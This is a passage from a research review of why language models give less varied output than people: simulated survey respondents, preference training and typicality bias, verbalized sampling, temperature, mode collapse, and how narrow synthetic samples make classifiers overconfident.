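Both models' answers look more like best guesses than random draws. They had less than a third of the unexplained variance of human answers, and they correlated better with both the conditional mean and the matched person's answers than random draws would.

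But the models were not simply giving the conditional mean, because then their total variance would have been only 0.192. The persona explained 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona alone produced about 1.22 times the total human variance in both models. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's on two. The dispersion ratios for total spread were about 0.93 and 0.78, so someone who looked only at those might think that little was missing.

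Much of this extra variance doesn't follow real differences between people. When the human conditional mean rose by 1 point from one profile to another, GPT-5-mini's answers rose by an average of 0.91, so it reproduced the real differences at about the right size. But the persona explained 2.4 times too much variance. The slopes for each question imply that about half of Gemini's persona-explained variance follows the human averages, and a little over two fifths of GPT-5-mini's does. The rest comes from differences between profiles that the regression did not find among people.

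Gemini ran at temperature 0, which partly explains why its answers varied so little. Its unexplained variance must therefore come mostly from features of the personas that the regression missed. GPT-5-mini ran at a fixed temperature of 1, and Suchecki and Florès tested how much its answers varied by putting every question to 1,000 of the personas three times. About 70% of the pairs of repeated answers were identical. The variance between repeats was 0.098, which is 12% of the variance among people that the persona leaves unexplained and about two thirds of the model's own unexplained variance. Most of the difference between one of its respondents and others with a similar profile would therefore change on the next request.

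The models were also wrong about the average answer, typically by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. About 80% of Gemini's respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of people. Because of such errors, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the conditional mean than people's were, with an average squared distance of 0.829 compared with 0.808. GPT-5-mini's distance was 0.773. After Suchecki and Florès corrected the average for each question, the distances fell to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini. So the finding that the models answer closer to the conditional mean than people do depends on this correction, at least for Gemini.

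### Cues that sound like the question

Suchecki and Florès used Shapley values to find out which attributes the models over-weighted. A Shapley value is the average improvement in the regression's fit from adding an attribute, taken over many orders of adding the attributes. Among people, the 21 personal values accounted for 37% of the explained variance and country for 32%. The shares were 53% and 14% for Gemini, and 70% and 9% for GPT-5-mini.

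The models often relied on the value that sounded most like the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 48% in Gemini's. In people's answers it accounted for 14%, and country was the best predictor. The prompt's layout may have contributed, since the values always came directly before the question.

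Next, Suchecki and Florès took 1,000 personas, removed the three most important attributes for each question, and had GPT-5-mini answer again. In another version, they kept the three attributes but replaced their values with "not recorded".

| | Variance explained by the persona | Unexplained variance | Total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full persona | 0.427 | 0.186 | 0.613 |
| Three attributes deleted | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.428 |
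| Three attributes "not recorded" | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.420 |

This is strong evidence against random drawing. The less we know about a person, the wider the range of answers they might give. In a simulator that draws at random, the variance that the deleted attributes used to explain would become unexplained, and the total would stay the same. In GPT-5-mini's answers, almost all of that variance disappeared. The most common option's average share rose from 45% to 55%, so the answers became more uniform when the model had less information about each person.

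The remaining 28 attributes made up for about 19% of what the three deleted attributes had contributed. They explained 0.184 of the variance when the model saw the full persona and 0.230 after the deletion. In an earlier run that removed only the most important attribute, the second-ranked one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. But the effect differed greatly between questions. Without household income, health and main activity, the variance in life satisfaction fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. For the question about admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group, the variance explained by the persona rose by about a quarter, and openness to new experiences became the best predictor.

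### The most common answer and biased training data

A model that has to choose one of several options can't give an average such as 2.6. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, work out the best strategy for this case. Suppose a share $p_i$ of people hold opinion $i$, with $p_1$ the largest, and the model gives that opinion with probability $q_i$. The chance that it matches a randomly chosen person is

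$$U=\sum_i p_iq_i\le p_1\sum_i q_i=p_1$$

A model is right most often if it always gives the most common answer. If opinion divides 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers, this model will be right 60% of the time. A model that gave the three answers in their true proportions would be right only 46% of the time.

Giving each group's most common answer also produces over-determination, which the conditional mean alone does not. When 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group say yes, group membership explains 4% of the variance. If everybody instead gives their group's most common answer, the total variance stays the same, but group membership explains all of it. Small differences between profiles become different answers, which may be part of why the persona explained so much in Suchecki and Florès's samples.

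Under Li and colleagues' accuracy-optimisation hypothesis, a model trained to be right as often as possible should give the most common answer for a persona, even if its training data contain the full variety of opinion. The rival explanation is that the data are biased. Some people write much more than others, and some opinions spread more widely, so the model could give narrow answers because it accurately reproduces a narrow body of text.

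Li and colleagues took questions on abortion and unauthorised immigrants from the 2020 American National Election Studies and put them to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, using 395 personas described by sex, race, education and religion. They used the probabilities the models gave to each option, so temperature had no effect on the results. On abortion, at least 95% of people gave the same answer in about 40% of the human groups. GPT-4 and the largest Llama gave one answer at least 95% of the probability in 80% of the groups, but the two smaller Llamas did so in only 40% and 30%. On immigration, the figure was 30% for humans and close to 100% for every model except the smallest Llama. The human groups averaged only 16 respondents, so many of them probably looked unanimous by chance, and the real differences are likely to be larger.

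When Li and colleagues weighted the groups by size, GPT-4's expected match rate on abortion was 0.49, between the 0.44 expected from drawing from the real distribution and the 0.56 expected from always giving the most common answer. On immigration, GPT-4 scored 0.55, and the corresponding baselines were 0.45 and 0.59. These results fit the hypothesis, but biased training data could also produce them if the bias happened to favour majority views.

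The hypothesis also fits some kinds of training better than others. Pretraining does not reward a model for being right as often as possible. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the expected penalty is

$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

This penalty is lowest when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. A model that gave zero probability to an answer found in 30% of texts would have an infinite penalty. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the proportions in its data. The incentive to give only the most common answer is more likely to come from post-training, where the reward depends on single responses. This would fit the comparison in *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), where the differences between groups were about 70% of their human size in three base models and about twice their human size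 in the post-trained versions.

A better test of the biased-data explanation is to give a model the right proportions and see whether it follows them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. It gave the first answer in all 200 requests. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Gaps in the training data can't explain this, because the prompt stated the proportions.

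Jang and colleagues found the same on 100 questions from Pew surveys. GPT-4o's simulated answers would match the real distribution only if 46% of them moved to another option, compared with 22% for the distribution the model described. Across questions, the errors in the simulated answers had almost no correlation (0.008) with the errors in the descriptions. If missing knowledge caused the errors in the simulated answers, they should have been largest where the descriptions were worst.

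Biased data or preferences acquired in post-training probably still affect which answer a model gives as typical. Only a third of people in the European survey answered "quite interested", so a tendency to give the most common answer would not by itself produce a sample in which 80% or 89% gave that answer.

Li and colleagues also suggest a remedy called synthetic variation. To find out what men think about abortion, a researcher would ask the model about men of every race, education level and religion, rather than about "a man", and average the answers according to each group's share of the population. This can help if the model gives different groups different answers. But it can only add differences between groups, so simulated people who share all the listed attributes will still agree too much.

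The added variation can also be wrong. Given personas with up to three attributes, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, as did half of the real respondents. When Li and colleagues added religion, the models' most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which only 23% of the respondents chose. This looks like another case of a model giving too much weight to the attribute that seems most relevant to the question.

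### Opinions that fit together too well

If a model's answers depend mainly on the persona, its answers to different questions will also correlate too strongly. Suppose the persona explains 19% of the variance in people's answers to each of two questions, the explained parts correlate at 0.6, and the unexplained parts are unrelated. People's answers to the two questions then correlate at only about 0.11. A sample of conditional means contains only the explained parts, so the correlation rises to 0.6.

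Suchecki and Florès measured this across all 15 questions with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many independent patterns the answers contain. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the correlation matrix, which are the amounts of variance along its separate directions. For 15 questions, it depends only on $\overline{r^2}$, the average squared correlation between two different questions:

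$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}=\frac{15}{1+14\,\overline{r^2}}$$

The ratio is 15 if no two questions correlate and 1 if they all correlate perfectly. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These values correspond to typical correlations of about 0.20, 0.38 and 0.36, so one answer can be predicted considerably better from another in the generated samples.

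Other models have the same problem. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 LLMs' answers to 52 attitude questions with people's answers in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The models' answers to different questions were substantially more tightly connected than people's. They over-emphasised the main dimension along which people differ and lacked some of the weaker patterns. When Barrie and Cerina held the persona's traits constant, the connections weakened far more in the models' answers than in people's, as we would expect if the persona produced most of the connections in the models' answers.

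This kind of error is easy to mistake for good data, because strong, simple relationships look convincing. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that evaluators count it as a failure when relationships are cleaner in a synthetic sample than in human data. It cites a study in which simulated respondents exaggerated the correlation between believing misinformation and intending to share it.

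### Noise in the human answers

One objection to all these comparisons is that human answers are partly noise. People misread questions, choose between two neighbouring options almost at random, or answer differently on a bad day. If most of the missing variance were noise, a model that left it out might represent people's opinions better than a survey does.

Noise lowers the share of human variance that a persona can explain, so Suchecki and Florès calculated how much noise it would take to account for the gap. They divided the human $R^2$ by an assumed reliability, the share of the variance that isn't noise, and corrected GPT-5-mini's $R^2$ with its measured reliability. At a human reliability of 0.7, the persona would explain 27% of the stable variance among people and 88% in the model. For the typical question, the two shares become equal only at a human reliability of 0.22, meaning that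 78% of the variation in human answers would be noise.

Suchecki and Florès couldn't measure the actual figure because they had no repeated human answers. Ahn and colleagues measured it using 49 questions that about 2,000 Americans had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. For each question, 61.2% of the variance between people was stable and 38.8% was noise, though some of this noise may be people who changed their minds. An LLM with a detailed profile of each person explained 5.3% of the variance, less than a tenth of the 61.2% it could have explained.

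Most of the stable variance came from people's views on particular questions, not from a general tendency to give high or low answers. Ahn and colleagues give the example of somebody who likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation. The same people's earlier answers recovered 58% of it, so much of what the model missed was real and predictable.

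We can apply this estimate to the European data, although the questions and countries were different. The human variance of 1 would then consist of 0.192 explained by the persona, 0.420 that is stable but unexplained, and 0.388 of noise. A perfect simulator without the noise would have a total variance of 0.612, almost the same as GPT-5-mini's 0.615. But the persona explains 0.468 of GPT-5-mini's variance, rather than 0.192, which leaves only 0.147 for everything else, most of it run-to-run variation.

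Noise is a more serious problem for the participation ratio. Suchecki and Florès treat reliability separately from the number of dimensions, but random errors also weaken the correlations between questions. If every question had a reliability of 0.612 and errors were unrelated across questions, removing the noise would raise the typical human correlation from 0.20 to about 0.32 and lower the participation ratio from 9.67 to about 6. The same correction lowers GPT-5-mini's ratio from 5.31 to about 4, while Gemini's ratio at temperature 0 stays near 5 because there is little noise to remove. The models' answers would still be too strongly correlated, but noise could explain much of the difference that Suchecki and Florès report. Noise is less likely to explain Barrie and Cerina's finding about persona traits, since random errors do not change the covariance between two answers or how much of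 it the persona accounts for.

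## How post-training narrows stories, reviews, code and other output

Language models also give narrow output when they aren't asked to play a person. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for making output more varied, open with a model that picks rock 99 times out of 100 in rock-paper-scissors. People may favour rock slightly too, but far less than that. Correctness doesn't explain the preference either, since no move is more correct than another. Some part of the model's training, most likely post-training, probably turned a mild preference into a near-certainty.

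### How a small advantage in reward becomes a near-certainty

Preference training steers an LLM towards responses that score highly with a reward model, the second model that predicts what raters will prefer. Most methods also penalise the LLM for moving away from the model it started as, so that it keeps the abilities it already had. If $p(y)$ is the probability of response $y$, $p_{\text{base}}(y)$ its probability before this training and $r(y)$ its reward, the training maximises

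$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it moves away. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise $J$, so $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $p$ gives

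$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and one answer earns 0.1 more reward than the other two. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that raters prefer one response to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward. With a difference of 0.1, raters would prefer the higher-reward answer only 52.5% of the time.

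| $\beta$ | A, B and C if A earns 0.1 more | A, B and C if C earns 0.1 more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.5%, 28.5%, 19.0% | 49.0%, 29.4%, 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.1%, 16.1%, 10.8% | 37.2%, 22.3%, 40.5% |
| 0.05 | 88.1%, 7.2%, 4.8% | 22.0%, 13.2%, 64.9% |
| 0.02 | 99.3%, 0.4%, 0.3% | 1.6%, 1.0%, 97.4% |

As $\beta$ falls, the favoured answer comes to make up nearly all of the responses, even if it was initially the rarest. A preference acquired in post-training could therefore produce a sample in which nearly every response gives the same answer, even though only a minority of people would choose it.

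GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the KL-regularized objective causes the collapse, regardless of the training algorithm. In their example of a low KL penalty weight, $\beta = 0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response with some probability in the base model keeps some. That is true, but the proportions can still change greatly. In the bottom row of the table, where A has the advantage, 1,000 draws would contain about three Cs instead of 200. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the first sum, the maximisation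 of average reward, which the penalty only partly offsets. The table fits this view, since a stronger penalty keeps the answers closer to their original proportions.

The formula does not yet explain the rocks. If A is the favoured answer, B and C earn the same reward, so their ratio stays 3 to 2 in every row. Three equally good moves should likewise keep their base-model proportions, unless something other than quality gives one of them a higher reward.

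### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters themselves break such ties, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias. Since a base model gives higher probability to text that resembles what it has read, they use its probabilities as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

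$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Only the first factor matters among equally good answers, and it works like a temperature of $1/\gamma$ applied to whole answers. With $\gamma=2$, the 50/30/20 split becomes about 66/24/10. With $\gamma=9$, the most likely answer has a probability of 99%, about the same as rock.

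To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5.

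These estimates use the average log probability per token, so they don't give $\gamma$ directly for a response of many tokens. But Zhang and colleagues also report that a difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied a response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. This corresponds to a reward advantage of at least 0.35. For an advantage of 0.35 and $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives 33 times the original odds.

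There is strong evidence that raters favour typical responses. The evidence about why is weaker, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give higher probability to the clearer one. In a wider check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, but this check did not match responses on correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one of the datasets. If the bias is real, collecting more ratings would not remove it. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the raters' taste for conventional responses.

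### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

If post-training leaves one dominant response to each prompt, a different kind of prompt may still produce varied output. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time. Their method, verbalized sampling, is to ask for five jokes at once, together with their probabilities. Even the most typical reply to that request contains several different jokes. The method relies on an ability that Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, which could describe a distribution it couldn't sample from.

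Zhang and colleagues tested it on models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generating 30 responses to each prompt. Their diversity score compares the embeddings of the responses and is 0 if all the responses mean the same thing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality out of 100.

| | Separate requests | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity of poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
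| Diversity of stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Diversity of jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Quality of poems | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Quality of stories | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Quality of jokes | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Human judges also found the output more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), their average rating for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 with separate requests to 3.01 with verbalized sampling.

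Asking for a list accounts for most of the improvement, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from also asking for probabilities. When Llama 8B could give up to 100 answers per question, it covered 92.4% of the possible answers when asked simply to list them all and 93.8% when also asked for probabilities. For GPT-4o, asking for probabilities lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%.

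Zhang and colleagues also simulated conversations in which one participant tries to persuade another to donate part of a small payment to charity. With verbalized sampling, the model playing the donor listed several possible replies at each turn, and the researchers drew one. The resulting donations were distributed more like human donations than those from direct prompting, and GPT-4.1 roughly matched a smaller model fine-tuned on real conversations. But the theory behind the method shows only that it recovers the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities are accurate, so it will repeat any mistakes the base model makes about people.

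### Book reviews and programs

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models' book reviews with readers' reviews on the website Goodreads. They took ten human reviews of each of 742 books, had each model write up to ten more, and used a classifier to label every review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books for which more than 95% of the reviews were positive. Because there were at most ten reviews per book from each source, this means that all of them were positive.

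| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
| --- | --- |
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 fine-tuned on example responses | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, also trained on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model's reviews were almost as mixed as the readers', but the assistants praised nearly everything. Asking for a review in the voice of one of ten named people lowered the share to 58.1% for Llama 2 Chat, but only to 97.6% for GPT-4. The differences between the Llama 2 models suggest that both kinds of fine-tuning contribute. We can't tell exactly how much each contributes, because different developers made Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat with different training examples.

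Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet solve 100 easy programming problems, and compared 20 correct solutions to each with 20 correct human ones. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms and resembled one another so closely that a plagiarism detector gave them very high scores, while it gave the human solutions zero. The models' solutions were also faster, used less memory and were correct more than twice as often as the average human solution, which helps a programmer who wants one working solution. But the comparison included no base model, because the open models couldn't solve the problems, so it doesn't show whether post-training made the programs alike.

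### Differences between people and random variation

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, isolated preference training better. They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, both models had the same base and some fine-tuning, but only one had learned from preferences. (In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from another AI rather than from people.)

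In one task, Murthy and colleagues asked people and language models to choose the colour that goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person saw all the words twice. If people have different associations, two choices by the same person will on average be more alike than choices by two different people, whereas if everyone has the same associations and varies only by chance, both pairs will differ equally. Murthy and colleagues turned the gap between the within-person and between-person differences into a score, which was 15.82 for people. Every model scored far lower, and the models trained on preferences mostly scored the same as or lower than their counterparts without that training.

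This score ignores random variation, which a standard deviation would count as spread. In their second task, which asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, simulated participants disagreed with one another at least as often as people do. But when Murthy and colleagues looked for groups with different underlying ideas of what a finch or a politician is, they rarely found more than one such group in the simulated samples, so most of the disagreement was noise. In the colour task, placing an unrelated or scrambled sentence before the question raised the score more than describing a person did, so even a higher score doesn't show that the model is simulating people with different views.

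### The stage at which variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could follow the loss from stage to stage because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released copies from each point in its training. One version, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another, Instruct, answers directly. Both went through three stages:

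- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model
- reinforcement learning (RL), which mostly rewards answers that a program can check.

A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The table gives changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

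| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same objective as pretraining and no rewards, so a model should end up about as varied as the examples it learns from. Think's examples came from only two other models, and its responses became similarly narrow. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This supports the biased-data explanation that Li, Li and Qiu contrast with their own, except that the narrow data came from post-training rather than the internet. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this narrowness by having a model rewrite real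 texts one at a time, so the variety comes from the originals.

RL-Zero kept 93% of its diversity, which seems to contradict the reward formula. It was trained without a penalty ($\beta=0$), so at the optimum it should give only the responses with the highest reward. But the formula describes where training ends if it runs to completion, and RL-Zero was far from that point. It answered 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Responses with equal reward also keep their relative probabilities, so training that rewards every correct answer alike may preserve much of the variety among them.

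Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% on maths and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions. Opinion surveys can't be checked this way because they have no correct answers.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training on checkable rewards often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts does.

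### Why a higher temperature mostly changes the wording

Olmo's stories became more varied in phrasing. For Think, a measure of how many different phrases they contain rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average distance between their embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling similar stories in different words. A judge model still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

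Temperature, the obvious setting to try, acts on one token at a time. At many points in a text, several words would do equally well, so a slightly higher temperature readily swaps one for another. But whether a review is positive may depend on just a few tokens, at which the model is almost certain. Suppose that at one of these, a model gives a probability of 98.9% to a word that leads to praise and 1% to one that leads to criticism. It spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense there.

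| Temperature | Praise | Criticism | Nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 95.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.0% | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.9% | 90.1% |

If 30% of human reviews were critical, no temperature would reproduce that share, because raising the temperature would make the text incoherent long before it made criticism common enough. Top-p sampling removes much of the nonsense at low temperatures, but with $p=0.95$ and a temperature of 1 it would also remove the criticism.

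Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off in Llama 2 Chat. They counted a review as valid if a language model gave its wording a high enough probability. Without top-p sampling, 99.8% of reviews were valid at a temperature of 1, but only 51.2% at 1.5. The reviews remained much more positive than human ones at every usable setting. Starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it over the first 50 tokens didn't solve the problem. In pretests for *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), some responses at temperatures of about 1.6 and above started out coherent and then turned into odd symbols and fragments of other languages.

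Temperature affects variety in vocabulary more consistently than variety in meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), meaning varied most within a run at intermediate temperatures. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared English and Czech texts written at temperatures of 0 and 1. The vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0 in every case except one model's Czech.

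However, *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that raising the temperature did make the output more diverse, though thinking in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1 worked about as well as thinking in English at 2. When an answer is a single token, incoherent text is also no longer a problem, and a higher temperature could in principle undo the sharpening caused by typicality bias. It would still not restore the right proportions of answers if their rewards differed.

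### Adversarial networks, images and tables

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, treat mode collapse as a persistent problem of generative models in general. It is best known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were a leading method for generating images before diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images, and the critic $D$ estimates the probability that an image $x$ is real. In the original version, they train against each other on

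$$\min_G\max_D\;\operatorname{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\operatorname{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

If the critic in a GAN stays fixed, the generator does best by producing only the image the critic scores highest. A generator trained on handwritten digits might therefore produce excellent 7s and nothing else. An LLM trained against a fixed reward model without a penalty is likewise rewarded for finding one high-scoring response and repeating it.

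But a GAN's critic keeps learning. Once it has seen too many 7s, it starts to reject them, and the generator may switch to 1s without ever covering all ten digits. A perfectly trained generator would match the real distribution, so mode collapse in a GAN means that training has failed to reach its goal. In preference training, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress, the goal itself can be a narrow distribution. Better optimisation might therefore fix mode collapse in a GAN but make an LLM's output even narrower.

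Modern image generators are mostly diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. They usually have a guidance setting $w$ that makes the image match the prompt $c$ more closely. Roughly speaking, it aims for

$$p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w=p(x)\exp\left(w\log p(c\mid x)\right)$$

This has the same form as the reward formula, with the match to the prompt as the reward and $w$ in place of $1/\beta$. Strong guidance gives clearer but less varied images. Asking for a doctor tends to produce pictures that are unmistakably of a doctor, much as a persona prompt can produce a caricature. Unlike post-training, guidance is a setting that users can often turn down.

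Generated tables can have the opposite problem from simulated surveys, in which the answers to different questions are too closely connected. Xu, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation*, using tables of American locations with columns for state, latitude and longitude. GReaT, a method that fine-tunes a small language model on a table, reproduced each column well on its own, but many of the points it labelled West Virginia lay outside the state. GReaT learns the columns in random order, which makes it hard to learn that latitude and longitude together determine the state. Xu and colleagues improved the results by working out which columns depend on which and generating them in a suitable order.

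People use "collapse" for several of these problems, and an invented population helps distinguish them. Half of its members score around 30 and half around 70, with a standard deviation of 8 within each half.

| | Mean | SD | Dispersion ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real population | 50 | 21.5 | 1 |
| The lower half is missing | 70 | 8.0 | 0.37 |
| Each half has an SD of 2 | 50 | 20.1 | 0.93 |
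| Every score is 10 points too high | 60 | 21.5 | 1 |

A GAN that draws only 7s has lost modes, and so has a model that never writes a bad review, although the missing reviews also shift the average. The life-satisfaction answers that Powdthavee collected were too close together within each income group, which is a loss of variance around the group means. A model can also get the average wrong without losing any spread. These problems need different corrections. Stretching the scores away from the mean would help with the life-satisfaction answers, but it wouldn't restore the missing bad reviews or correct a wrong average.

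### Base models also miss the human spread

Post-training can't explain all the missing variety. Even the models without preference training in the study by Murthy and colleagues varied far less than people in the colour task. In four survey experiments in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), instruction-tuned models varied less than people when answering the same question repeatedly, while base models gave far more invalid answers and were less stable. Some researchers use base models to generate more varied training data, but the added variety isn't necessarily the kind they need.

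*SimBench* (2025) tested how well models predict the distribution of people's answers. Base models were more accurate than instruction-tuned models on questions that divide people, but less accurate on questions where most people agree. A researcher who tested only one kind of question could wrongly conclude that post-training always helps or always hurts.

Whether a model's answers vary too much or too little can also depend on the question. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), GPT-4o's answers to one question from the World Values Survey did not vary, although people's answers varied substantially. On another question, models without preference training varied more than people. A version of the open model Tulu 3 that researchers had fine-tuned on this survey also gave the same answer every time to the first question, so training on human data doesn't guarantee human-like variation.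 Skobelev and colleagues found that models can start out too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the dataset.

This makes it risky to blame post-training for a particular survey result. Powdthavee, for example, compared assistants with people rather than with their base models, and a prompt's wording or a low temperature can also narrow a sample. To measure post-training's contribution, a researcher would have to give the same personas and questions to every stage of one model, with the same sampling settings, as Karouzos and colleagues did with stories and code.

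## What narrow samples do to models and analyses built on them

Narrow samples do most of their harm when someone treats them as real data. In the two-group example, the generated sample had the right group means, 40 and 60, but a standard deviation of 5 within each group instead of 15. Suppose a developer uses it to train a classifier that infers a person's group from their score. When two groups are equally large and have normal curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that someone with score $x$ belongs to the second group are

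$$\log\frac{P(2\mid x)}{P(1\mid x)}=\frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the group means. The boundary lies where the log-odds are zero, which is at 50 in both samples. But the slope depends on the variance, so the generated sample makes it nine times too steep.

| | According to the generated sample | Among real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
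| Best boundary | 50 | 50 |
| Error rate at that boundary | 2% | 25% |
| Change in log-odds per point | 0.8 | 0.089 |
| Probability that a score of 55 comes from the second group | 98% | 61% |

If the developer tests the classifier on more generated scores, it will make about 2% errors. Real people's scores overlap much more, so it will get about 25% of them wrong. No other classifier that uses only the score could do better, so the narrow sample hasn't caused any wrong decisions yet. But it has made the classifier overconfident. On real people, the classifier's average confidence is 96%, although only 75% of its answers are right. Under the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, its average penalty would be 1.86, compared with 0.69 for answering "50%" every time.

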